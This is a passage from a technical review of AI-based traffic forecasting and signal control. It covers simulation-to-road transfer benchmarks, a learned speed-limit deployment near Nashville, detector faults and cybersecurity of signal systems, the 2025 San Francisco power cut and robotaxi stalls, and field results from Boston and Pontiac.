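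Other positive results are harder to attribute to the forecast. In *SelectLight*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated two Chinese networks of 28 junctions each. A planner that minimised the delay predicted for the next two minutes cut queueing delay by 16% and 21% compared with actuated control, and by more than a third compared with max pressure. These controllers differ in much more than their use of predictions. When traffic on one network doubled, the planner fell to fourth of seven methods.

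In Hayat and Raffelsberger (2026), *Prediction is Better than Detection*, simulated drones watch for jams and report them to the signals. Acting on predicted jams reduced jam duration about twice as much as acting on detected ones. However, the predictor is mostly the jam detector with looser thresholds, and a prediction can also trigger an extra cut in the opposing green, which may account for some of the gain.

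Bus route redesign raises the same question of how much of the gain comes from forecasting. *Predict-then-Optimize Framework for Public Transport Line Redesign under Fluctuating Traffic Conditions* (Guo, Touzout and colleagues, 2026) redesigned Beijing's bus lines in simulation, using hour-ahead forecasts with errors modelled on those of DCRNN. Average travel time improved by up to 25.8% when traffic varied strongly. A single redesign under constant traffic already improved it by 11.4%, so a large part of the gain came from better routes rather than from forecasting.

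### Training a forecast on the cost of decisions

Decision-focused learning changes what a forecaster learns to minimise. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial, gives the loss for one case as

loss = c · w*(ĉ) − c · w*(c).

Here c is the list of true costs, ĉ is the forecast of those costs, and w* gives the best decision for any list of costs. The loss is the true cost of the decision based on the forecast, minus the true cost of the best decision. In the crossroads example, where the cost is the number of stranded cars, forecast A has a loss of 3 and forecast B has a loss of 0.

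Training on this loss is difficult. A model normally learns through many small adjustments, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A small change in a forecast usually leaves the signal plan unchanged, so the loss stays flat until the plan changes, then jumps. Researchers therefore train on smoother substitutes for the loss. The software may also have to solve the decision problem again for every training case, which takes a lot of computing time.

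Liu writes that the method helps most when the model is too simple for the data. In the tutorial's example, a driver chooses between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and a road whose cost depends on conditions such as the weather. If the driver relies on the straight line that best fits the data, they switch roads when the measure of conditions is 4, but the right point is about 1. Another line fits worse overall but gives the right switching point. If the model can represent the true relation, ordinary training usually needs less data than the method to learn it. Liu also recommends collecting more data near the switching point, which for a signal would mean the mornings when two plans are almost equally good.

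A similar idea applies to estimating where people travel from and to. Many patterns of trips produce the same counts on the roads, and conventional methods pick the one that best fits past data. Wang, Fan and Royset (2026), in *Decision Aware Origin-Destination Demand Estimation with Structurally Constrained Data*, instead choose, among the patterns that fit the counts, one that should lead to the best decisions. This led to better decisions in their numerical experiments. Since the true trips are unknown, the method relies on an earlier estimate, and a poor one could lead to a bad choice of pattern.

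Field evidence comes from a different public service. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a project with Sierra Leone's government to allocate medicines to clinics. The model's training gives more weight to clinics that are likely to run short, because errors there do the most harm. In 2023 the system went into use in five randomly selected districts out of 16, and consumption of the allocated products was an estimated 19% higher than it would otherwise have been. The project also replaced a spreadsheet, pooled data across clinics and calculated allocations for each clinic directly, so the 19% is the effect of the whole system, not just the training method.

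## Moving a learned controller from simulator to road

Researchers trained the learned signal controllers described so far in simulated traffic and mostly tested them there too. Real streets differ from the simulator, and the resulting loss of performance when a city deploys a controller is called the simulation-to-reality gap. Researchers have measured this gap in detail by moving controllers from one simulator to another, but they have much less evidence from real roads.

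### Why training happens in a simulator

Training in a simulator avoids exposing real drivers to the weeks of trial and error that reinforcement learning needs. A simulator can also repeat the same rush hour under different policies and run many copies at once.

Two simulators are common in this research. SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility) moves each vehicle in steps of less than a second, and a car-following rule sets its speed according to the gap to the vehicle ahead. CityFlow works similarly and is built for training on large road networks. Both simplify traffic. For example, cars in SUMO never collide at a junction, because the software turns a potential crash into an emergency stop.

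### One gap at a time

Al Rafi and colleagues built their benchmark, Sim2Signal, to measure how much each kind of difference between simulator and road reduces a controller's performance. They trained the controllers in CityFlow and used a modified version of the same network in SUMO to stand in for the real city. The table lists the 33 settings.

| What differs | In training | On the stand-in street | Settings |
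|---|---|---|---|
| What the controller observes | Accurate vehicle counts | Random errors, dead detectors, a short detection zone, or all three | 16 |
| How actions take effect | A new phase starts at once, and any phase can follow any other | A delay of 20 to 60 seconds, or rules on phase order and green times | 9 |
| How vehicles move | Quick acceleration and braking | Loaded vehicles, rain or snow | 4 |
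| What the city values | The controller's own reward | A hidden mix that can include emissions, safety or fairness | 4 |

The streets come from Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Each city supplied one junction and one larger network, making ten networks with up to 16 signals each. The two base controllers were PressLight and a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table.

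Al Rafi and colleagues first matched the two simulators. With no deliberate changes added, the average trip took 0.3 to 19 seconds longer in SUMO than in CityFlow, so larger losses come mainly from those changes. They then tested 18 remedies across 3,760 runs. Each remedy could use up to 300 simulated hours of further training, at most 100 of them on the simulated street that stood in for the real one.

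The next table shows the DQN controller's extra average travel time in seconds. Each figure is the median across the ten networks, calculated from the benchmark's detailed results. Average trip times in the training simulator ranged from 30 to 355 seconds.

| Change | No remedy | Training under varied or changed conditions | Estimating what changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phase starts 20 seconds late | 404 | 297 | **22** |
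| Detectors cover only the last 20 metres | 343 | **101** | 171 |
| Snow | 218 | 108 | **93** |
| Counts with large random errors | 154 | 45 | **35** |
| Each detector has a 20% chance of being dead | **48** | 143 | 59 |

The delay caused the largest loss, but the best remedy recovered about 95% of it. Dead detectors caused the smallest loss, and both remedies in the table increased it. The size of a loss is therefore a poor guide to how much of it a remedy can recover. Methods that estimate what changed did better in most rows, though not when the detection zone was short.

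The test by Al Rafi and colleagues favours the remedies because it scored each one on its five best versions out of up to 100 evaluations, but scored the controller without a remedy only once. A city cannot try 100 versions on a street and keep the best five. All runs also used a single random seed, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### Predicting the queue after the delay

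Many real signals show a countdown before they change, so a requested phase starts after a delay. In the benchmark, the controller decides every 10 seconds, so with a 20-second delay, two earlier decisions are always still pending.

Suppose 12 cars are queueing on the side street and 3 on the main street, and the two 10-second decisions still waiting to take effect both give the side street a green light. Every 10 seconds, five cars leave the side street and one arrives, while three join the main-street queue. When a new decision takes effect 20 seconds later, the side street will have 4 cars and the main street 9. A controller that acts on the present queues will choose more green for the side street, even though the main street will by then have the longer queue.

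Delay-aware prediction estimates what the queues will be when the decision takes effect and chooses a phase for those queues. One version, Delayed-Q, applies a learned traffic model once for each pending decision. Another, PRLight, makes the whole prediction in one step and includes information from neighbouring junctions. Training a controller under the delay but having it act on current readings recovered much less of the lost performance, as the table shows.

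Prediction also helped when the assumed delay was wrong. The methods assumed a delay of 20 seconds, but when the true delay was 60 seconds, Delayed-Q still cut the median loss from 529 to 85 seconds. Delayed-Q helped much less at Hangzhou's single junction, where a 20-second delay caused a loss of 243 seconds without a remedy and 213 seconds with Delayed-Q.

The delay also affects simple rules such as max pressure. On Tempe's 16 junctions with a 20-second delay, the average trip took 582 seconds under max pressure, 554 under the unmodified DQN controller and 96 under Delayed-Q. A city planning to install any controller that responds to queues should therefore measure how long its signals take to carry out a request.

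### Shielding and the rules on phase order

Real signal programs also forbid some changes. Suppose a controller estimates future reward at −12 for a left-turn phase, −15 for the side street and −30 for keeping the present phase, but the program forbids switching to the left-turn phase. In the benchmark, the signal ignores a forbidden request and keeps the present phase, which has the worst estimate. Shielding removes the forbidden option before the controller chooses, leaving the side street as the best option.

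The phase rules caused some of the smallest losses in the benchmark. Adding a shield, which enforces the rules, to each of three training remedies reduced the loss further, and shielding combined with domain randomization worked best. Domain randomization trains a controller on a different random version of the simulator in each episode. In this case, each version forbade a random 20% to 45% of the normally permitted phase changes, which teaches the controller to choose well among the phases that remain.

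### When the readings are wrong

To prepare controllers for faulty readings, domain randomization varied the detection zone, the random errors and the share of dead detectors all at once during training. On Tempe's 16 junctions, this helped when all three faults occurred together, cutting the extra travel time from 309 to 64 seconds in the harshest combination. But when the only fault was a 20% chance that each detector was dead, it raised the extra travel time from 14 to 159 seconds. Controllers trained for several faults at once may have learned to rely too little on readings that were mostly sound.

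Reconstruction trains a model to turn faulty readings into accurate ones, and the controller acts on the result. Four other methods compress the readings into a short code meant to leave out the effect of the faults. Reconstruction had the lowest median loss across the observation settings, but no method was reliable on every network. With a 20% chance of a dead detector, the controller did best with no remedy on six of the ten networks.

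When each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 5, max pressure, a simple rule, gave shorter trips than the unmodified DQN controller on seven of the ten networks. At Bullhead City's single junction, trips averaged 130 seconds with max pressure and 1,107 seconds with DQN. A fixed-time plan, which uses no readings, averaged 183 seconds there. With a 20% chance of dead detectors, the DQN controller was faster than max pressure on seven networks. A dead detector reports an empty lane, so the phase for a long queue may appear to have little pressure.

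### When cars move differently

In the snow setting, cars accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared, compared with 2.6 in normal conditions. Some of the extra travel time is unavoidable because slower cars take longer under any signal. At Tempe's single junction, snow added 29 seconds to the average trip under a fixed-time plan and 1,036 seconds under the unmodified DQN controller. The best remedy reduced the DQN controller's increase to 71 seconds. The average trip was then 214 seconds, slightly shorter than the fixed-time plan's 221.

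Grounded action transformation makes the simulator respond more like the street. Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation…*, describe its two learned models:

1. The forward model, trained on data from the street, predicts the next traffic state there after a given action.
2. The inverse model, trained in the simulator, finds the action that would produce that state in the simulator.

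Suppose ten cars are waiting and the controller chooses to give them a green light. In the simulator, five would remain after 10 seconds, but the forward model predicts that eight would remain on a snowy street. The inverse model picks a phase that would leave about eight in the simulator, perhaps one that serves only some of the lanes. The simulator runs that phase instead, and training treats the outcome as the result of the original choice, so the controller learns that a green light clears fewer cars in snow.

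The next queue at a junction also depends on how many cars neighbouring junctions send. One model for the whole network could include these flows, but it becomes harder to train as the network grows. Turnau and colleagues instead give each junction its own pair of models, which include the readings and actions of nearby junctions. In the Sim2Signal tests with the DQN controller, this neighbour-aware version had a smaller loss than the basic method in 17 of 20 cases. Domain randomization, which needs no data from the street, did better than the neighbour-aware version in 11 of the 20 cases, worse in eight and equally well in one.

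### When the city values something else

In Al Rafi and colleagues' last group of tests, the controller trained on its usual reward but the benchmark scored it on a different goal. The researchers measured the difference as regret:

regret = score of a controller trained on the true goal − score of the controller under test.

Safety is hard to score in SUMO because cars do not crash. The benchmark instead counts near misses, where the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds. Time to collision is the distance to the car ahead divided by the closing speed, so a car 12 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.2 seconds and counts as a near miss.

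Fairness was even harder to define. Al Rafi and colleagues first penalised differences in the number of cars that got through from each approach. A gridlocked junction scored well because it served every approach equally badly, so they added a penalty for waiting. A city that writes its own reward function could make the same mistake.

Of three methods for inferring the hidden goal from a single score after each run, one improved on the unmodified controller and the other two did worse. The successful method estimated the weight of each component from the scores of short trial policies, then retrained the controller in the simulator. Part of its advantage comes from keeping the original controller whenever that scores best. A city avoids this problem to the extent that it can state its goals in advance and measure them in the simulator.

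### When demand shifts

Sim2Signal keeps traffic demand the same in both simulators, but real demand changes. Taschin and Tonguz (2025), in *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, measure how far demand has moved from the pattern on which a controller trained. They start from the GEH statistic, which traffic engineers use to compare two hourly flows A and B:

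GEH = √(2 × (A − B)² / (A + B)).

Engineers usually accept a value below 5 for the GEH statistic, which compares simulated and observed hourly traffic flows. Flows of 600 and 720 cars per hour give 4.7, while flows of 100 and 220, which also differ by 120, give 9.5.

Taschin and Tonguz compare two traffic scenarios by counting the cars that make each movement in every five-minute interval. For each movement and interval, they calculate √((A − B)² / (A + B)), where A and B are the counts in the two scenarios. The distance between the scenarios is the number of results above 5. Suppose 30 cars turn left in every interval of one scenario, while in the other 10 turn left in nine intervals and 90 in the remaining three. Both total 360 an hour, so an hourly comparison shows no difference. The new distance is 3, because only the three busy intervals exceed the limit.

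This formula omits the factor of 2 and, as written, uses five-minute counts instead of hourly flows. Its limit of 5 would then correspond to about 24 on the usual scale, so it is not the threshold engineers are used to.

To test the distance measure, Taschin and Tonguz simulated 20 scenarios at one junction, each with 4,000 vehicles in an hour. They trained a learned controller, FRAP++, on each scenario and tuned an actuated controller to each, then ran every version on all 20. Larger distances between the training and test scenarios went with longer travel times and fewer cars served. Distance predicted the learned controller's results better than the actuated controller's, though the learned controller did not necessarily lose more performance. Every scenario had the same total demand, and cars set off at random times throughout the hour, so the test shows little about sudden surges.

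This result is compatible with Sim2Signal. Taschin and Tonguz found that a larger change in demand does more damage to a controller, and Al Rafi and colleagues found that the amount of damage does not predict how much a remedy can repair. A city could use the distance to decide when to retest a controller, but not to choose the remedy.

Training on varied demand can help a controller handle unfamiliar traffic. Kwesiga and colleagues trained one controller on a single demand pattern and another on three, then tested both on a very different pattern against an actuated signal tuned for it. The controller trained on one pattern did worse than the actuated signal on the eastbound approach, while the one trained on three did better on most movements. Training on three patterns took about 1,250 simulated hours instead of 500, and barely reduced performance on the original pattern.

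Methods that adapt to new traffic are not always reliable either. Taschin and colleagues tested MetaLight, which trains on many scenarios so it can adjust quickly to a new one. It did reasonably well in some conditions but had errors of up to 22% in others.

### Learned speed limits on a Nashville highway

Hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which a real signal controller runs the lights for simulated traffic, is a step between simulation and the road. Al Rafi and colleagues mention such tests with commercial controllers. The tests can reveal delays and forbidden phase changes, but the drivers are still simulated.

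A learned system has controlled speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville since 8 March 2024. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of the highway, in both directions. Every 30 seconds, the software chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each sign. The goal is to slow drivers gradually before they reach a queue.

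All the signs share one policy. For each sign, the policy receives the speed and occupancy at that sign and at the next one upstream, as well as the limit planned for the next sign downstream. The reward favours low limits in congestion, gradual reductions before a queue and higher limits when traffic allows. Training used a simulated seven-mile stretch with eight signs and assumed that only 5% of drivers obey the limits. The policy was then tested on a simulated 17-mile stretch with 34 signs, and on live sensor data without controlling the signs.

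Four safeguards limit what drivers see:

- Limits fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next, so 70, 60, 50 is allowed but 70, 50, 30 is not. The software removes choices that would break this rule before the policy picks a limit.
- Limits stay close to the actual speed of traffic. If the policy chooses 30 mph while cars are moving at 43, the software raises the limit to 50, or to 10 mph above the next sign's limit if that is lower.
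- No sign exceeds the legal maximum for its stretch of road.
- No single sign shows a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it. In the sequence 30, 60, 50, the middle sign changes to 30.

The traffic centre's own software then checks the limits again before posting them.

From 8 March to 24 April 2024 the system made 8.9 million decisions. The last three safeguards left the policy's choice unchanged 81% of the time westbound and 87% eastbound. Most of the changes were at ten signs with a lower legal maximum, where the policy often chose 70 mph in free-flowing traffic. Excluding those signs, the safeguards left the policy's choice unchanged 98% of the time westbound and 97.5% eastbound. This fell to 93% in the westbound morning peak and 87% in the eastbound afternoon peak, so the safeguards intervened most often when traffic was heavy.

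Zhang and colleagues also compared sensor readings from the road and the simulator. Real days differed from one another more than simulation runs did, and the largest differences were between the road and the simulator. The researchers consider the policy robust because it rarely needed correction despite this mismatch. However, a safeguard detects only limits that break its rules, so it would miss one that is allowed but unhelpful.

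The results show that the system could run continuously within its rules, but they do not include crashes or travel times, so they do not show whether it made the road safer or faster. Zhang and colleagues cite a Belgian study that found 18% fewer injury crashes after variable speed limits were introduced, but that does not show whether a learned policy works better than a rule-based one.

The Nashville result is also only limited evidence about traffic signals, because drivers can ignore a bad speed limit, while a poorly chosen signal phase holds all the traffic on an approach at a red light.

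## Sensor faults, lost connections and attacks

The safeguards on Interstate 24 limit which speeds the signs can show, but they don't check whether the sensor readings used to set those speeds are right. Road detectors often fail, communication links drop out, and people can interfere with both. A city system therefore needs ways to recognise bad data and a simpler mode to fall back on.

### Detectors that fail while still reporting

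A detector that keeps sending wrong values is harder to notice than one that stops sending data. *Measuring Traffic* (2008), which describes California's freeway data, lists several such faults in wire loops. A stuck loop reports a car all the time or never. A chattering loop can register one car several times, and cross-talk makes a loop respond to signals from its neighbour. Sensors can also drift, for example by slowly losing sensitivity until they miss motorcycles, while each reading still looks plausible.

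At an actuated signal, a loop detector that is stuck on triggers a green in every cycle, even when the street is empty, while one that is stuck off can leave drivers waiting at a red light. When a loop stops registering cars, the usual temporary fix is to give its phase the maximum green every cycle. According to FHWA, this can increase delay at the junction by 50% or more.

### How often detectors fail

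The most detailed failure records come from California. Rajagopal and Varaiya (2007) reported in *Health of California's Loop Detector System* that only 60% of the state's freeway sensors gave reliable measurements on a typical day in 2005. That share varied widely between districts.

| District | Failed on a given day, late 2005 | Never worked, January 2005 to March 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 40% | 24% |
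| Los Angeles and Ventura | 35% | 16% |
| San Diego and Imperial | 5% | 3% |

Much of the trouble was probably in the communication lines rather than in the road. Most sensors failed and recovered repeatedly without a repair. No Bay Area sensor worked every day of the period, but 40% would have if enough of their data had arrived. Crews from Caltrans, the state transport department, made 9,310 visits to suspect sensors in the Bay Area and Los Angeles districts. About two-thirds of the visited loops showed no improvement, and the rest improved only marginally.

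These figures are about twenty years old. Caltrans' *2026 Performance Benchmark Report Preview* (2026) rates 20% of the state's traffic management equipment as in poor condition in 2025, against a target of 10% for 2027. That category includes more than detectors, so the 20% isn't a detector failure rate.

A detector can also appear to work but count inaccurately. Researchers in Oregon compared counts from 40 loops with manual counts over 15 minutes, and only 16 loops came within 10% of the manual count, according to Northern Arizona University's *Automated Identification of Traffic Detector Malfunctions*. After this study, the Oregon Department of Transportation recommended continual monitoring of detector health, whatever the technology.

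### Finding faults and filling gaps

California's archive tests each detector every midnight. A working detector should send 2,880 readings a day, one every 30 seconds, and the software checks how many arrived and whether their values are reasonable. A sensor that fails at 7 a.m. is therefore flagged only after both rush hours have passed. Rajagopal and Varaiya note that the tests do not check accuracy, and that the network would look significantly worse if they did. Minnesota's system also grades every loop detector once a day, using 13 measures (Minnesota Transportation Research, *Improving Traffic Volume Estimates*, 2020).

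Comparing neighbouring detectors can reveal faults that testing a single detector misses. If 100 cars pass one detector and only 60 pass the next, with no exit between them and no queue building up, at least one count is wrong. *Optimal Detection of Faulty Traffic Sensors Used in Route Planning* (2017) predicts the readings of 40 Los Angeles sensors from their nearest neighbours and raises an alarm when a reading is too far from its prediction. Allowing a smaller difference catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. A crash can make a working sensor differ from its neighbours, so software that deletes every unusual reading may delete the first sign of an incident.

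Missing readings should be marked as missing, but many datasets store them as zeros. A zero count then looks like an empty road, and a zero speed like a standstill. If three successive speeds are 60, missing and 58 mph, the two real readings average 59 mph, but storing the missing one as zero lowers the average to 39. *Reconstructing the Traffic State by Fusion of Heterogeneous Data* (2009) describes a fault in which the detectors on a stretch of road froze for ten minutes and then recorded zero speed for another ten. Error codes sent with the data identified the fault. The researchers deleted all twenty minutes and estimated the missing speeds from the remaining data. The reconstructed speeds looked mostly natural, but they contained a false pattern where congested traffic changed to free flow.

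The best way to fill a gap in sensor data depends on how long it lasts and how many sensors it affects. As in forecasting, the last reading works for a gap of a few minutes and the historical average for one of several hours. Readings from neighbouring sensors can help in both cases, unless a broken line cuts off every sensor on the road. *Learning Higher-Order Interactions from Incomplete Spatiotemporal Data with Mixtures of Hypergraph Laplacians* (2026) tests that case by removing a full weekday of data from every detector on one of five Bay Area freeways. Its method, which also learns from sensors on other roads, had the lowest error of the methods compared. Between 73% and 82% of the congestion it reconstructed was real, so software should label filled values as estimates because an operator would still see some queues that did not exist.

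### Removing sensors from a forecasting model

Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, measured how well traffic forecasters work when dead sensors send zeros. They trained four networks on complete Californian freeway records from two datasets, PEMS04 with 307 sensors and PEMS08 with 170, to forecast flow, speed and occupancy for the next hour. They then replaced all readings from randomly chosen sensors with zeros, tested the networks again without retraining them, and averaged the results over three random choices of sensors.

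The table shows the MAE on PEMS04, in standard deviations and averaged over the three quantities. The last two columns give the share of sensors that had been lost when the error passed a limit based on 10% of the average reading, a common upper bound for traffic management.

| Model | All sensors | 10% lost | 20% lost | Limit passed, PEMS04 | Limit passed, PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2STGNN (graph network) | **0.159** | 0.666 | 1.347 | 4% | 11% |
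| Mamba4Traffic (state-space model) | 0.167 | **0.320** | **0.466** | **11%** | **16%** |
| DCRNN | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.589 | 6% | 9% |
| Trafformer (transformer) | 0.229 | 0.412 | 0.529 | 4% | 12% |

D2STGNN was the most accurate model with every sensor working but became the least accurate when a tenth of them were missing. Its 4% limit on PEMS04 is about 12 missing sensors out of 307. Even San Diego's district, the best of the three in the Californian records, had 5% of its sensors out on a given day.

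Zeros are especially harmful to speed forecasts. The networks receive each reading as its distance from the mean in standard deviations. In PEMS04, a flow of zero is 1.3 standard deviations below the mean, which is normal on a quiet night, but a speed of zero is 7.7 below, lower than any speed in the dataset. Error grew more for speed than for any other quantity in five of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

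The experiment probably overstates the damage for a city that fills in missing readings, because nothing in the networks' input marked the zeros as false. It may understate the damage from a broken line, which cuts off neighbouring sensors together rather than at random. The 10% limit is also lenient for some uses, because it applies to an average of three quantities that is dominated by speed. Even with every sensor working, all four models' occupancy forecasts were off by more than 10% of the mean.

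### What probe data leave out

Probe data don't depend on loop detectors, which can break, but they miss people without phones or connected cars. Suppose 20 cars are waiting on each of two approaches, and four on the first and one on the second report their positions. The average reporting rate is then 5 in 40, or 12.5%. Software that divides both counts by this rate estimates 32 cars on the first approach and 8 on the second, and gives the first too much green time.

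Counting all cars on each approach for a while would correct this, because it gives the separate reporting rates of 20% and 5%. Collecting more days of the same data would not help, because the same drivers would still be missing. Travel times from probe data are less affected, as long as reporting drivers wait in the same queue as everyone else. Pedestrians and cyclists without phones do not appear in the data at all, so a city that judges a new timing plan only by probe data cannot tell whether they wait longer.

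### Layers below the software

If the forecasting or control software fails, simpler equipment at the junction still limits what can happen. Each layer catches different faults.

The conflict monitor is a separate device that checks the lights themselves. If it detects conflicting greens, it puts the junction into flashing mode until a technician fixes the fault. In Texas a malfunction makes every side flash red, according to TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*. Under the state rules published by Caltrans (2026), every signal needs an independent flasher, and the flashing must continue if the controller is removed or switched off. The monitor cannot detect a signal head that wind or a crash has turned towards the wrong street, according to Jefferson County's *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic*. The monitor itself can also fail, and Reno A&E's *MMU-1600G Series Operation Manual*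 (2015) recommends testing it at least once a year.

The local controller normally stores its own timing plans and enforces minimum greens and clearance times, so it catches requests from the optimising software to make a green too short or skip a yellow. It cannot detect that a stored plan is years out of date.

If the central link fails, the local controller can run its stored plan. Coordination then depends on the clocks at each junction. If one clock is 15 seconds slow, cars that used to arrive as the light turned green now wait 15 seconds at a red. The controller switches to the stored plan only when the link stops sending data, so this fallback doesn't help when the link stays up but delivers old or wrong data. Checking the time stamp on each command would catch old data but not wrong data.

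Finally, an operator can overrule the software. California requires each signal to have a manual switch that sets it to flashing, and *Traffic Control Signal Features*, a chapter of an older US federal manual, lists manual control and officers directing traffic as alternatives during a failure. Operators can catch almost any kind of fault, but only at junctions they are watching.

A legal but badly chosen green passes every automatic check. Suppose 45 cars are queueing on a side street after a concert, and a dead detector reports none. The controller gives that street its 10-second minimum green, then a proper yellow and all-red. No greens conflict, the timings are within limits, and the connection works. Shielding would also allow this timing. Detecting the error requires a comparison with actual conditions on the street, such as a second detector, a limit on queue length or a call from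 a driver.

### Deliberate interference

Attackers can exploit the same weak points that make a system prone to accidental faults. In 2014, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a road agency's networked signals with its permission and changed the lights. The system had basic weaknesses, such as unencrypted links and default passwords. The conflict monitors would still have prevented clashing greens, so the main danger was delay. In 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned of flaws in one company's controller software that could let an outsider control its traffic functions. The agency generally advises keeping such equipment off the public internet and behind firewalls.

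Traffic signals that rely on data from connected cars are vulnerable to false reports. In 2018, a team that included Michigan researchers found in simulation that false data from a single car could cause severe congestion in one such system. Researchers have also shown that small, deliberate changes to the readings of some sensors can greatly increase a graph-based forecasting model's errors across the network. Including altered readings in the training data reduces the damage but does not remove it.

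Digital signatures can show which device sent a message, but not whether the message is true. A controller should therefore also compare vehicle reports with its own detectors, and limit how much green a single unconfirmed report can add. Iteris' *Process Signal Control Conflict Monitoring*, part of a US reference design, compares the signal information broadcast to connected cars with the lights on display. If they disagree, it stops the broadcast and sets the signals to flash. Locked cabinets, changed passwords, software updates and a log of every timing change protect the controller.

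### The San Francisco power cut

All the layers at a junction need electricity, including the flasher. At about 13:04 on Saturday 20 December 2025, an electric arc started a fire at a substation of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) in San Francisco. The most likely cause was the failure of an insulating board, according to Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026), an investigation that PG&E commissioned. More than 120,000 customers were without power at the peak. About 80% had it back within 13 hours, and the rest over the course of three days.

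The city started its response late because it lacked information. PG&E did not tell the Department of Emergency Management about the fire for two hours, Local News Matters reported from a hearing in February 2026. PG&E also sent customers wrong estimates of when their power would return. Its chief executive, Sumeet Singh, said that an algorithm produces these estimates from limited data. A fire at a major substation may also have been unlike most of the outages in that data.

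The power cut stopped trains as well as traffic lights. It affected the train control computers in the city's Muni subway, and staff could no longer see where trains were in the tunnels, according to a notice quoted in IBTimes UK's *San Francisco Blackout Sparks Chaos After Substation Fire Cuts Power to 130,000* (2025). The transit agency sent replacement buses onto streets where the signals were dark. SFMTA's *Keeping San Francisco Moving in Challenging Times* (2025) describes how the agency used generators to restart signals at several difficult junctions, while parking officers worked in shifts from Saturday to Monday to direct traffic at others.

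Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation came too close together and formed a backlog. Cars waited in the street for an answer.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported in March that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. That can be enough if cars request help at different times, but during the power cut hundreds requested it within a few hours. Planning ambulances for ten neighbourhoods together fails in a heatwave for the same reason, because demand rises in all of them at once. Some of the stopped taxis also blocked other taxis. Stanford CIS points out that remote help may struggle in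 this situation if it handles each car separately, since one car may have to move before another can.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the figures for the area without power. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, or about two per car. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. The effects reached the emergency services:

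- A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Waymo cars blocked fire crews on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation.
- Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on it, mostly on hold.
- A stopped car held up one Muni vehicle for 41 minutes.

The 911 centre received 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, so its staff lost time to the hotline on an unusually busy day. SFMTA cautions that most of the extra calls were unrelated to driverless cars, and that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It also believes that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

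Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions with less hesitation. From July 2026, a state law required driverless car companies to let emergency crews reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. That month, after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, the mayor asked the state for rules covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, Waymo's cars caused backups during a flood. The following week, the company stopped all service in the city before more storms arrived, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026).

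## What cities have measured on their streets

To find out whether a new signal system shortens people's waits, most cities compare traffic before and after the change. The results are usually positive, but they depend on which junctions the city picked, when it measured and whose journeys it recorded. The best-documented systems suggest new timing plans to engineers or use detector readings to plan ahead. Most field evidence on controllers trained by reinforcement learning comes from the Nashville speed limits.

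### Boston and Google's Green Light

Boston has applied Green Light's suggestions at more than a quarter of its 900 junctions with signals. Franklin-Hodge, writing for the Eno Center for Transportation, reports that delays fell by an average of 13% at the modified junctions and 27% at several busy ones in Back Bay. At about a third of the locations, engineers reversed the change because it brought no improvement or had bad effects.

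Franklin-Hodge does not say whether the 13% includes the changes that the city reversed. If it covers only the two-thirds that the city kept, the average over every junction where the city tried a change is about 9%, counting each reversed change as zero.

Reversing the changes that appear to fail can also make the remaining ones look better than they are. Suppose new signal timings have no real effect at 100 junctions, but measured delay happens to fall by 10% at half of them and rise by 10% at the other half. If engineers reverse the 50 that look worse, the other 50 show delay falling by 10% on average. Measuring the remaining junctions again a few months later would remove this error.

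Google's own early figure was higher. In *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI*, Matias (2023) wrote of a potential for "up to 30%" fewer stops, when the service covered 70 junctions in 12 cities. The number comes from Google's analysis of traffic before and after changes in 2022 and 2023. Unlike Boston's average, it is the top of a range, covers only coordinated junctions and counts stops instead of delay. If ten cars each wait 40 seconds at a red light instead of 60, delay falls by a third but the number of stops stays the same. Matias also estimates that emissions could fall by up to 10%, which Google modelled by treating all traffic as one type of fuel-burning vehicle.

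The City of Boston's *Project Green Light* repeats the 30% figure as a general potential and explains that the city's traffic centre evaluates each change with Google and the traffic-data company INRIX, which means Google helps to evaluate its own suggestions. Some of the opportunities Google found came from broken detectors or wrongly configured signal plans, so part of the gain may come from repairs that an ordinary inspection would also have prompted.

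### Seven junctions in Pontiac, Michigan

A trial in Pontiac compared conventional signal retiming with retiming from probe data at seven junctions along 2.5 miles of Telegraph Road (Jerome, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Automatic Signal Retiming for Large Scale Networks with Vehicle Trajectory Data*). A consultant first retimed the signals from traffic counts between November 2023 and February 2024. In March 2025 the researchers installed plans based on the positions of about 7% of vehicles, and they revised those plans in July.

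The table gives weekday averages per vehicle at each junction. All percentages are changes from October 2023, before either retiming.

| | October 2023 | Conventional, March 2024 | Probe data, March 2025 | Probe data, revised, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
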